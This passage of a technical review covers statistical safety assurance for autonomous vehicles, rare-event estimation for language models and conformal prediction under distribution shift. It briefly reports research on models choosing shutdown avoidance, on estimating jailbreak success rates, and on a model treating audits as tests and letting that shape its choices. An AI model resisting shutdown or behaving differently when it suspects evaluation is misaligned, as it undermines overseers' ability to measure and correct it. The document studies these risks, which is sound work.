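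An assessor usually knows more than the road tests show, such as how engineers verified the emergency braking system. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it needs a complete prior, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends largely on that prior. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the assessor needs one mile fewer than in the RAND calculation. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an assessor with no particular beliefs, the assessor needs only about 176 million miles.

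Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the system. Here there are two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the true fatality rate is at or below an engineering goal ε.
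- The rate is certainly no lower than a floor, the best that current vehicle technology allows.

Suppose the car has k fatalities in n miles, and the assessor wants to claim that its rate is at most p, where p is above the goal. Zhao and colleagues prove that the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₂)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

L(x) is proportional to the probability of the test record if the true rate is x. The worst prior therefore puts all its weight on two rates, x₁ somewhere between the floor and the goal, and x₂ at or just above p. It puts none between the goal and p, because weight there would raise the posterior probability that the car's true rate is below p.

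With no fatalities, the worst x₁ is the goal itself and the worst x₂ is just above p. A car that barely misses the requirement is the hardest bad car to tell from a good one. For 95% confidence, the formula then reduces to

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, and the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues report results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives results for other levels.

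| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The method needs fewer miles than the RAND calculation if the assessor starts at least half convinced, and more if not. The 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this justification could come from a simple safety system that takes over when the learned one goes wrong, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. They concede that nobody has solved the problem of supporting beliefs this strong for cars.

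The method is more practical for modest targets. For example, an assessor might want to show that an inspection robot on an offshore rig fails at most once in 1,000 miles, when the goal is once in 10,000. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the robot meets the goal, the test needs about 830 miles without failure instead of about 3,000. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates lower than that.

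### How caution can produce optimism

Assuming that a car meeting the goal only just meets it gives the worst case when there are no fatalities. After one fatality, the same assumption is far too optimistic, so it cannot replace the search for the worst prior.

Suppose the claim is a rate of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the prior confidence is 90%, and the car has had one fatality. An assessor who places that 90% at the goal would accept the claim with 95% confidence after about 1.1 billion miles. The theorem requires 3.88 billion miles, and at 1.1 billion it guarantees only about 0.02% confidence.

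The difference arises because a fatality is much stronger evidence that a car isn't almost perfect than that it isn't good. The stated beliefs allow the whole 90% probability to be placed on the lowest possible fatality rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never have a fatality in a billion miles, so a single one shifts nearly all the probability to the bad car.

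The conservative answer therefore depends heavily on the floor. If the floor were one in 10¹² miles, 2.2 billion miles would be enough. If the assessor allowed for a rate of exactly zero, one fatality would eliminate the 90%, and no further driving could restore confidence. After a failure, the method is safe but may be too pessimistic to use. For example, a car that passed with 69 million fatality-free miles and then had a fatality would need about 1.5 billion more miles to support the original claim.

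### Confidence in the next few years

Decision makers may not need a failure rate at all. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, bound the chance of any mishap over a limited future period. The assessor states one belief, the probability P that the software has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If the system has completed T trips without one, the chance that it completes the next kT without one is at least the minimum, over all failure rates q, of

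[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

With P at 90%, a clean record supports about 94% confidence that a future period five times as long will also be free of mishaps. At the worst q, the past record had about a 69% chance of being clean. A higher q would probably have revealed the faults already, and a lower q would make a later mishap less likely.

A fleet of constant size that runs for two months without a mishap therefore has good prospects for the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet makes the same number of future trips in less time, so a year without a mishap supports similar prospects for only about another year and a half.

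For the same record, the rule of 3/n gives a much less favourable answer. After a million clean trips, it allows up to 15 mishaps in the next five million. Bishop and colleagues get a better answer only because they start with a 90% belief that the software is faultless. If that belief is only 50%, a clean record supports 95% confidence in a future only a fifth as long as the past. They point out that experts have been badly wrong about such beliefs. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The belief may be reasonable for a crane that moves itself around a factory, but it is harder to defend for a learned system on public roads.

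### When failures come in clusters

These calculations assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why they may not be. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and one error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause others. Independence is more plausible for a system that engineers reset between rare uses, such as an emergency shutdown system.

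Salako and Zhao model dependence between failures with two unknown numbers, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time. If its failures are independent, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If they come in runs that last 1,000 tests on average, the chance is 98%, so an assessor learns almost nothing from a clean record.

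Even a small suspicion of clustering can undo a long clean record. Suppose an assessor needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and starts with three beliefs:

- 90% that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and failures are independent;
- 9% that the rate is 1 in 1,000 and failures are independent;
- 1% that the rate is 1 in 1,000 and failures, once they start, never stop.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the system meets the requirement |
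|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 38% |

Confidence falls because the good system has less than a 1% chance of passing all 50,000 tests, while the system with endless runs of failure has a 99.9% chance. If the assessor instead saw one failure followed by a success, that would rule out endless runs of failure, and confidence after 50,000 tests would be close to 100%.

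Salako and Zhao prove that, under conservative Bayesian inference, a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. If the assessor's initial confidence is too low, clean tests eventually reduce it, and Salako and Zhao call testing futile in that situation. But they find conditions under which assuming that tests are independent does little harm. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the worst prior for a clean record, which assigns good systems the kind of dependence between tests that makes a clean record unlikely and bad systems the kind that makes it likely.

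Trials may also differ in difficulty. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, objects that a single failure rate, including the one used in conservative Bayesian inference, applies only to the mix of road conditions it was based on.

### From test prompts to billions of messages

Testing a language model costs less than testing a car, but people use language models far more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once per million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

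Independence matters here too, because a model's failures depend on the prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure and the others never do, a developer who tries 1,000 different prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. A developer who tries 100 prompts ten times each also runs 1,000 tests, but has a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

Counting failures also discards information. A model that answers a prompt safely may have had a 1% chance of answering it harmfully, or a one in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, the developer can calculate it from the model's own word probabilities without ever seeing the text appear. Their method then extrapolates to a larger number of prompts:

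1. Compute the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is among the test prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

In effect, the method assumes that the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

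They tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that ask for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

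The method did better than the normal curve at forecasting the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold that no test prompt had reached. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the normal curve. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 background instructions to test for misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. Developers need forecasts for cases where no test has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the normal curve.

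### Trusting an extrapolated tail

These forecasts are not upper bounds. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to later work.

The forecasts are also sensitive to a few test results. If the highest probability among the 1,000 prompts in the example were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. If it were 10⁻³·⁵, the forecast would rise to 6.4%. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

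A more basic risk is that the tail changes shape beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a separate kind that almost always causes the failure. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss that kind 99% of the time, so the fitted line would describe only ordinary prompts. In deployment, 100,000 prompts would include at least one of that kind 63% of the time. Bahadur and Savage's argument about averages applies here too. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them against billions of prompts would cost too much.

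### Reweighted sampling

Other methods try to observe the rare event itself. Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common. To correct for the change, it counts each output x that shows the event as p(x)/q(x), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

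Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the proposal distribution produces the event 10% of the time, always with the same weight. With 1,000 draws from the proposal, the typical error is about 10% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 11 million draws to match that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. For some prompts, a harmful response appears only after 10,000 or more samples.

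An unbiased estimate can still be too low almost every time. Suppose the event takes two forms, each with a true rate of 1 in 200,000. The proposal produces the first form in 10% of draws but the second only once in a million draws. In 99.9% of runs, 1,000 draws will miss the second form, so the estimate will be about half the true combined rate, and nothing in the results would warn the developer. In the remaining 0.1%, the estimate will be about 500 times too high, which makes the average across runs correct.

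*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Its method combines samples from a series of increasingly biased distributions. With about 400 million generated words and word fragments for each method, direct sampling produced few or no examples in the tails, while the combined samples reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower. The researchers computed 96% intervals by resampling their simulation runs, but caution that the actual coverage may not be exactly 96%. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their full size when the simulations were made twice as long, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

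### Staged sampling

Staged sampling splits a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If each of five stages has a 10% chance given the one before, the event has a 1 in 100,000 chance. After each stage, the method keeps the samples that got furthest and continues from copies of them. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about 100,000 samples for an event with that rate, compared with 10 million for direct sampling.

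Liu and colleagues apply the idea to partly written text. Their method pauses the model at intervals, groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, and divides the sampling evenly among the groups. It doesn't change the model, and it weights the texts to account for their true probabilities. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any number of samples and any grouping.

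In one test, the event was a toxic continuation of a children's story. Its true rate was estimated from about a million direct samples, and each method was then run 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The last row of the table shows the calculated result for direct sampling with the same number of samples per run.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
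|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, using the model's internal state and then a toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns a proposal | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

The best method's average estimate is within 4% of the reference rate, but the error in a single run is typically larger than the rate itself. This method needs about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. The other three specialised methods are less precise than direct sampling, but they seldom return zero. The reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000 is also rough, because it is based on only 13 events in about a million samples.

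Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of later broadening the definition of harm. They reused samples from the original runs to estimate the rate under a looser definition, whose reference rate was about seven times as high. The two methods with proposals underestimated the new rate by about 60% because their proposals targeted the original event. The staged method's errors were between 1% and 14%.

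### Why an accurate estimate is not an upper bound

SCARCE works in stages, using the internal representations of a model that judges whether a response is harmful. Wang and colleagues used it to estimate how often a group of users, a small fraction of them malicious, would get past a model's safety training. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates used to measure that error were uncertain by about 28% either way. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the method on new labelled data, which reduced it to 2.9%.

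They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ (true probability)/δ

The guarantee limits overestimates. With δ at 5%, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate, so an estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies a true rate of at least 1 in 2 million. The guarantee sets no upper limit on the true rate, so even a method that always returned zero would satisfy it. The proof assumes that the estimate at each stage is not too high on average, an assumption that Wang and colleagues call conservative, although underestimates are the dangerous error for safety.

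The same limitation applies to every unbiased estimate of a probability. Because the estimate can't be negative, it can only rarely be far above the true probability, but it could be far below it most of the time. Liu and colleagues' formula for the spread of their estimate holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity, so it doesn't give an upper bound for a single run either. With direct sampling, however, the 13 toxic stories among a million give a 95% upper bound of about 2.0 per 100,000, assuming only that the samples are independent.

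A developer who has to rely on estimates can choose one that errs on the high side. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared four methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model output a particular word or word fragment. They tested the methods on three small models, for rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and took the true rates from an earlier study that had run about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text.

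The two importance sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest events. An older method, which splits the model's internal activations into components and recombines them as if they were independent, usually gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's staged method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one target to the next. It assumes a particular distribution for the activations, and they traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch between that distribution's tail and the actual tail.

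With roughly equal penalties for both kinds of error, the staged method did best on two of the models and about tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method did best. A developer looking for catastrophic failures may therefore prefer the older method, but its bias toward high estimates comes from a false independence assumption and isn't guaranteed to hold for another model or another event.

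## When does a valid bound fail in use?

A user can compute a bound correctly and still suffer far more harm than it seems to allow, most often because the new cases differ from those used to set the bound.

### New cases unlike the old ones

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on 60 of these patients and tested them on another 61. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, depending on the classifier. Eniolade then applied the same classifiers and thresholds to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 24% of whom had the disease. Coverage fell to between 21% and 25%.

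The prediction sets gave little sign that coverage had failed. One classifier returned a single label for 99% of the Boston patients, and about three quarters of those labels were wrong. Another returned a single label for every patient and covered the true label for 23.7% of them, exactly the rate it would get by labelling everyone as diseased. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 features, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian data. Eniolade calls this a stress test, and it doesn't show how far coverage would fall at a hospital with complete records.

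A large calibration set doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers to fill in eight fields of supply-chain records. The training data ended in January 2020, the calibration data came from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the test data came from after July 2020. Every classifier had more than 35,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%. The table shows six of the eight fields, averaged over 50 training runs.

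| Field | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Lee traces the worst failures to classifiers that depended heavily on one feature whose values then changed. For sales group and shipping conditions, that feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and the test records. The prediction sets got smaller as coverage collapsed, so a user who judged reliability by set size would have trusted the predictions more. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for all eight fields, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. The share of a classifier's decisions that rested on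 its top feature predicted the fall much better, but only for gradient-boosted decision trees.

AI models that recognise tests create a similar mismatch, because their behaviour under test is a poor sample of their behaviour in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitoring models in use is also getting harder.

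The most direct check is to label a few of the new cases. If a bound has 95% coverage, four or more of 20 new cases will fall outside it only 1.6% of the time, so four misses are a strong warning. Twenty cases would certainly have exposed a collapse like the one in Boston, but a fall to 85% coverage would go undetected about two times in three.

If the check fails, the user can recalibrate on cases from the new site, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests for clinics with different equipment or a different mix of diseases. A 95% bound needs at least 19 labelled local cases. Recalibration restores coverage but does not improve the model. The classifiers ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance, so a valid 90% set would have to include both labels for at least 58% of them.

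### Reweighting the old cases

Sometimes the new cases have no labels yet, but the user knows how the mix of cases has changed. For this situation, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight w, which is how common such cases are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. The margin q is then the smallest calibration error such that the cases with errors up to q carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose error is treated as infinite.

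Suppose 20% of the engineer's production used to be thick parts, and 60% is now. Thick parts get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and thin parts get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 4 of the 19 calibration parts were thick, a new thick part carries

3 / (15 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 + 3) = 13%

of the total weight. This is more than the 10% of misses that a 90% bound permits, so the method gives no finite bound. The engineer would typically need 27 calibration parts for this, compared with 9 if the mix had not changed. By a common rule of thumb, the 19 reweighted parts are worth only about 10 ordinary ones.

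Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage when the test cases resembled the calibration cases, but 82.2% when they oversampled certain types of test case. Weighting raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one random split to the next because the effective sample was smaller. In a replication of the experiment, the method in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) kept coverage closer to 90% with intervals of similar width.

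Both experiments used the true weights, which the researchers knew because they had created the shift. A user has to estimate them, and Tibshirani and colleagues say that this takes a large set of unlabelled new cases. The engineer could get one cheaply by measuring the thickness of new parts without breaking them. The method also assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes is unchanged. If a new resin makes thick parts weaker, reweighting the old parts will not reveal it. Reweighting also does not help with a type of part that is missing from the old data.

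### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that needs no knowledge of the change, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The system adjusts its working error level α_t after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working level by 4.5 percentage points, which widens later sets, and each success raises it by 0.5 percentage points.

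If the working level starts at 10%, it can never fall below −4.5%, because at any level below zero the set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss. Adding up the steps then shows that the number of misses never exceeds a tenth of the cases by more than (0.1 + 0.045)/0.05 = 2.9, however the data change. This long-run guarantee is strong, but some of the sets are useless. Three misses in a row take the working level from 10% to −3.5%, and the next seven sets exclude nothing.

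In Lee's experiment, the adaptive method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst fields, but its sets for sales group contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Only the sets for shipping conditions remained usable, containing about 30% of the 45 possible answers. Retraining the classifiers every quarter raised coverage for shipping conditions by 19 points in a single run but barely raised it for sales group.

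A bound with a low miss rate over several years can still miss often in a single month. The 2021 guarantee for short periods required the user to know the size of the shift, the data to follow a particular kind of random process, and the model to stay fixed. Gibbs and Candès dropped all three in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), though this version still needs the distribution of errors to be reasonably smooth. Both versions also need the true outcome soon after each decision. A shop that forecasts daily sales has the actual figure by evening, but the engineer never learns the exact strength of a part that goes into service and holds.

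### A good average and a badly served group

Even when nothing changes, 95% coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose a bound has 95% coverage across a hospital's patients but only 60% for a tenth of them. Of every 1,000 patients, the bound fails for 40 of the 100 in this group and 10 of the other 900, so it is 36 times as likely to fail for a patient in the group as for one outside it.

This can happen whenever the model makes larger errors for one group and everyone gets the same margin. For example, it happens if the errors have the same normal spread for everyone, but the model overestimates the group's values by about two standard deviations:

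| | Nine tenths of patients | The other tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with one shared margin of 2.29 standard deviations | 98.9% | 60% |
| Margin needed for 95% coverage of these patients, in standard deviations | 1.64 | 3.68 |

Calibrating each group separately fixes the problem and also gives most patients a tighter bound. But each group needs 19 calibration cases of its own for a 95% bound, so a hospital needs about 190 random calibration cases before a group of this size typically has enough.

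Average coverage can also fall if a poorly covered group becomes more common. If the group grew from a tenth of the patients to half, average coverage would fall from 95% to 79%, even if coverage within each group stayed the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes this effect for diseases that are more common in some regions than in others.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) examines patients who lack a particular measurement, for whom a model's errors may differ. It distinguishes coverage over all patients, within each group and within each hospital. When a study pools hospitals, a group's coverage can look good because too much coverage at one hospital offsets too little at another. Setting a separate threshold for each group gives each its own margin, but this doesn't help if a group's errors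 are different at a new hospital.

### Why no method can cover every individual

Ideally, each patient would have 95% coverage given everything known about them. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about how outcomes vary.

Suppose a method offers this guarantee after seeing 50 labelled cases, and patients differ in enough measurements that no two are identical. Take a new patient and the group of people very similar to them, who make up one in 100,000 of the population. Imagine a second world where everyone in that group has some extreme outcome and everything else is the same. In either world, there is a 99.95% chance that the 50 cases include no one from the group, so the method would almost always produce the same prediction set for the new patient in both worlds. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, that set must contain the extreme outcome about 95% of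 the time. The extreme outcome could have been any value, so nearly every prediction set must contain nearly every possible outcome. Bahadur and Savage's result about averages rests on the same idea.

A user can avoid this limit by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Otherwise they can only get guarantees about groups common enough to appear in the calibration data.

### Guarantees for each action

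For a decision maker, a natural way to form the groups is by the action taken. Zhu and colleagues require that, for every action a,

Pr(utility ≥ promised floor, given that the rule chooses a) ≥ 1 − α

A surgeon who operates on the rule's advice then knows that at least 95% of such operations meet the floor, whatever happens to the patients the rule sends home. Calibrating the thresholds is circular, because it must be done on the patients who get surgery, and who gets surgery depends on the prediction sets, which depend on the thresholds. Zhu and colleagues solve this by calibrating the thresholds for all actions together, while trying each possible diagnosis for the new patient.

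Their guarantee holds for any number of exchangeable calibration cases, but rare actions may receive far more caution than they need. Under mild conditions, coverage for an action exceeds the target by at most

(number of actions) / ((n + 1) × probability of the action)

In the X-ray experiment, the rule had four actions to choose from and chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients. With 1,000 calibration cases, the limit would be 15 percentage points, which has no effect when the target is 95%, because coverage can exceed that target by at most 5 points. Bringing the limit down to one point would take nearly 15,000 cases. In practice, though, the average set in that experiment grew only from 3.25 diagnoses to 3.37.

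The X-ray task is also simple in that the patient's diagnosis is the same whatever the doctor does. When the action changes the outcome, as a drug does, each action needs its own set of likely outcomes. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses such sets and studies which guarantees on them justify choosing the action with the best worst case. It treats an action with an empty set as having the highest possible utility. This is convenient for proofs, but a user should examine it before adopting it in practice, because an empty set can be a sign that something has gone wrong, as it was in Eniolade's test, where one classifier returned empty sets for more than half of the Boston patients.

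### Protection against the wrong harm

A bound on utility is only as reliable as the table of utilities used to compute it. RAC, the algorithm from Kiyani and colleagues, does not account for the size of losses outside the prediction set. In the X-ray task, it would make the same decisions if leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated had a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, because further testing has a utility of at least 4 for every diagnosis.

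Modest scores in the same table can change the decision. RAC orders a test for a patient whose set contains normal lungs and COVID-19. If testing a healthy person scored 1 instead of 4, perhaps because the test is invasive, the highest worst-case score would be 2, for both quarantine and antibiotics. A doctor could then prescribe antibiotics to someone who is either healthy or has a viral infection.

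One remedy is to run the rule with several tables that the people affected would accept and look closely at the decisions that change. Another is to use a rule that accounts for the size of losses outside the set, such as CVaR or Wang and Dobriban's rule. Such rules need a reliable figure for the worst loss, so they help with a catastrophe whose severity the user understands but do little about one that nobody has thought of.

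The list of outcomes can also be incomplete. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that reads handwritten postcodes and is given a page with an insect squashed on it. The program has to divide its probability among the ten digits because it has no "none of the above" option. Developers can't simply add that option, since they rarely have data that represent everything it could include.

Suppose 3% of a clinic's patients have a lung condition that is not among the four diagnoses. If the calibration data contained no such patients, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 0.97 × 95%, or about 92%, and none of these patients gets a set with the right answer. If the calibration data did contain them, marked as "other", conformal prediction would count them as misses and widen the other patients' sets until overall coverage returned to 95%, but the 3% would still get sets without the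 right answer. A safer system would send a patient to a doctor when the scan looks unlike the calibration scans, although no test for this can catch every unfamiliar case.

Collecting more data does not help if the bound is on the wrong quantity. If the engineer's part is more likely to crack after years of small loads than to break under one large load, testing another thousand specimens under a single load will give a very precise bound that has little to do with how the part is likely to fail.

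### Reading the bound as one patient's probability

A 95% guarantee describes a long run of cases, but the reader usually has one case in mind. Rudner and Toner explain a 95% forecast range for the day's temperature as a promise that 95 out of 100 similar predictions will be right. Without further assumptions, "similar" has to mean all the method's forecasts, so the range may be right well under 95% of the time on stormy days.

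The error is systematic for prediction sets with two possible labels. A set that contains both "disease" and "no disease" can't be wrong, so every miss falls on a patient with one label or none. Suppose the sets have 95% coverage, 40% of patients get both labels, and the other 60% get one. The single labels are then right for (95 − 40)/60 = 92% of the patients who get them. If 80% of patients get both labels and the rest get one, the single labels are right only 75% of the time. A doctor who takes a single label to be 95% certain is therefore overconfident.

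Eniolade cites a reasonable call for clinical AI tools to communicate uncertainty for each patient, and presents the prediction sets as a chart in which the colour of each patient's bar shows which labels the set contains. But the method guarantees coverage only on average, so a reader who sees a "disease only" bar learns which label is in the set without getting a probability for that patient.

Developers can reduce the problem by measuring what users will rely on. For a two-label classifier, they can report how often a single label was right in cases not used for training or calibration. Showing with 95% confidence that single labels are right at least 95% of the time takes 59 such single-label cases without an error; patients who received both labels do not count. Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for each action serve the same purpose, because each applies to the patients who received the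 same recommendation. Rudner and Toner add that interface design and user training affect whether people interpret the numbers correctly, and that a confident output can still be wrong when the input is unlike anything in the tests.

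## How much caution is worth its cost?

A bound can hold exactly as promised and still leave the decision maker worse off than a looser one would. Consider a shop that buys a perishable product for 2 a unit, sells it for 3 and throws away what is left. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3 thousand units, so the forecast is 2 thousand. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *When Robustness Meets Conservativeness*, use this problem as a test case. A cautious shop puts an interval around the forecast and prepares for the worst demand inside it, which means ordering the interval's lower end. The results, in thousands, follow from the uniform distribution:

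| Coverage of the interval | Order | Average profit | Worst profit | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (forecast only) | 2.00 | 1.25 | −1.00 | 17% |
| 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.31 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0% |

Average profit peaks at 33% coverage, so caution up to that point doesn't reduce it, and losses are already rarer. At 50%, the shop can no longer lose money, and its average profit is less than 2% below the peak. At the customary 95%, it is 21% below. That much caution makes sense for a shop that must earn at least 0.9 every time, but not for one that only needs to avoid a loss.

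### Good options turned away

Strict tests reject good options as well as bad ones. Suppose the engineer approves a design only if 299 specimens in a row hold, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% break. A design with a true breakage rate of 0.1%, a tenth of that limit, would still fail this test 26% of the time.

Some of the caution comes from the method of proof, not from the data. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (Bertsimas and Boucher, 2025) cites an earlier method, based on general bounds from statistical learning theory, that needs at least 240,000 validation cases to guarantee that a constraint holds 90% of the time, and even then needs a wide set. A single conformal bound with 90% coverage needs 9 cases, or 29 for 95% confidence in that coverage. Bertsimas and Boucher build their sets from the model's own training loss, including every outcome whose loss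 is below a limit. On synthetic data, these sets had radii up to ten times smaller than those of other methods with the same guarantee. Their tighter guarantees assume that the uncertain quantities are independent given the features, which is hard to check with few cases.

A pessimistic rule can also prevent the collection of data that would change its decision. Suppose an established treatment is worth 0.5, and a new one has averaged 0.7 over four patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per patient. The 95% lower bound for the new treatment is 0.29, so a pessimist keeps the old one. If the average stayed at 0.7, trying the new treatment on 13 more patients would raise the bound above 0.5, but the pessimist never does so. If the new treatment really is worth 0.7, the loss is 0.2 per patient, or 200 over a thousand patients. If it is worth only 0.29, the total loss from trying it on 13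 patients is 2.7. A short trial is therefore worthwhile if many patients will follow and a bad result does no lasting harm, but not if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

### Estimating both sides of the trade

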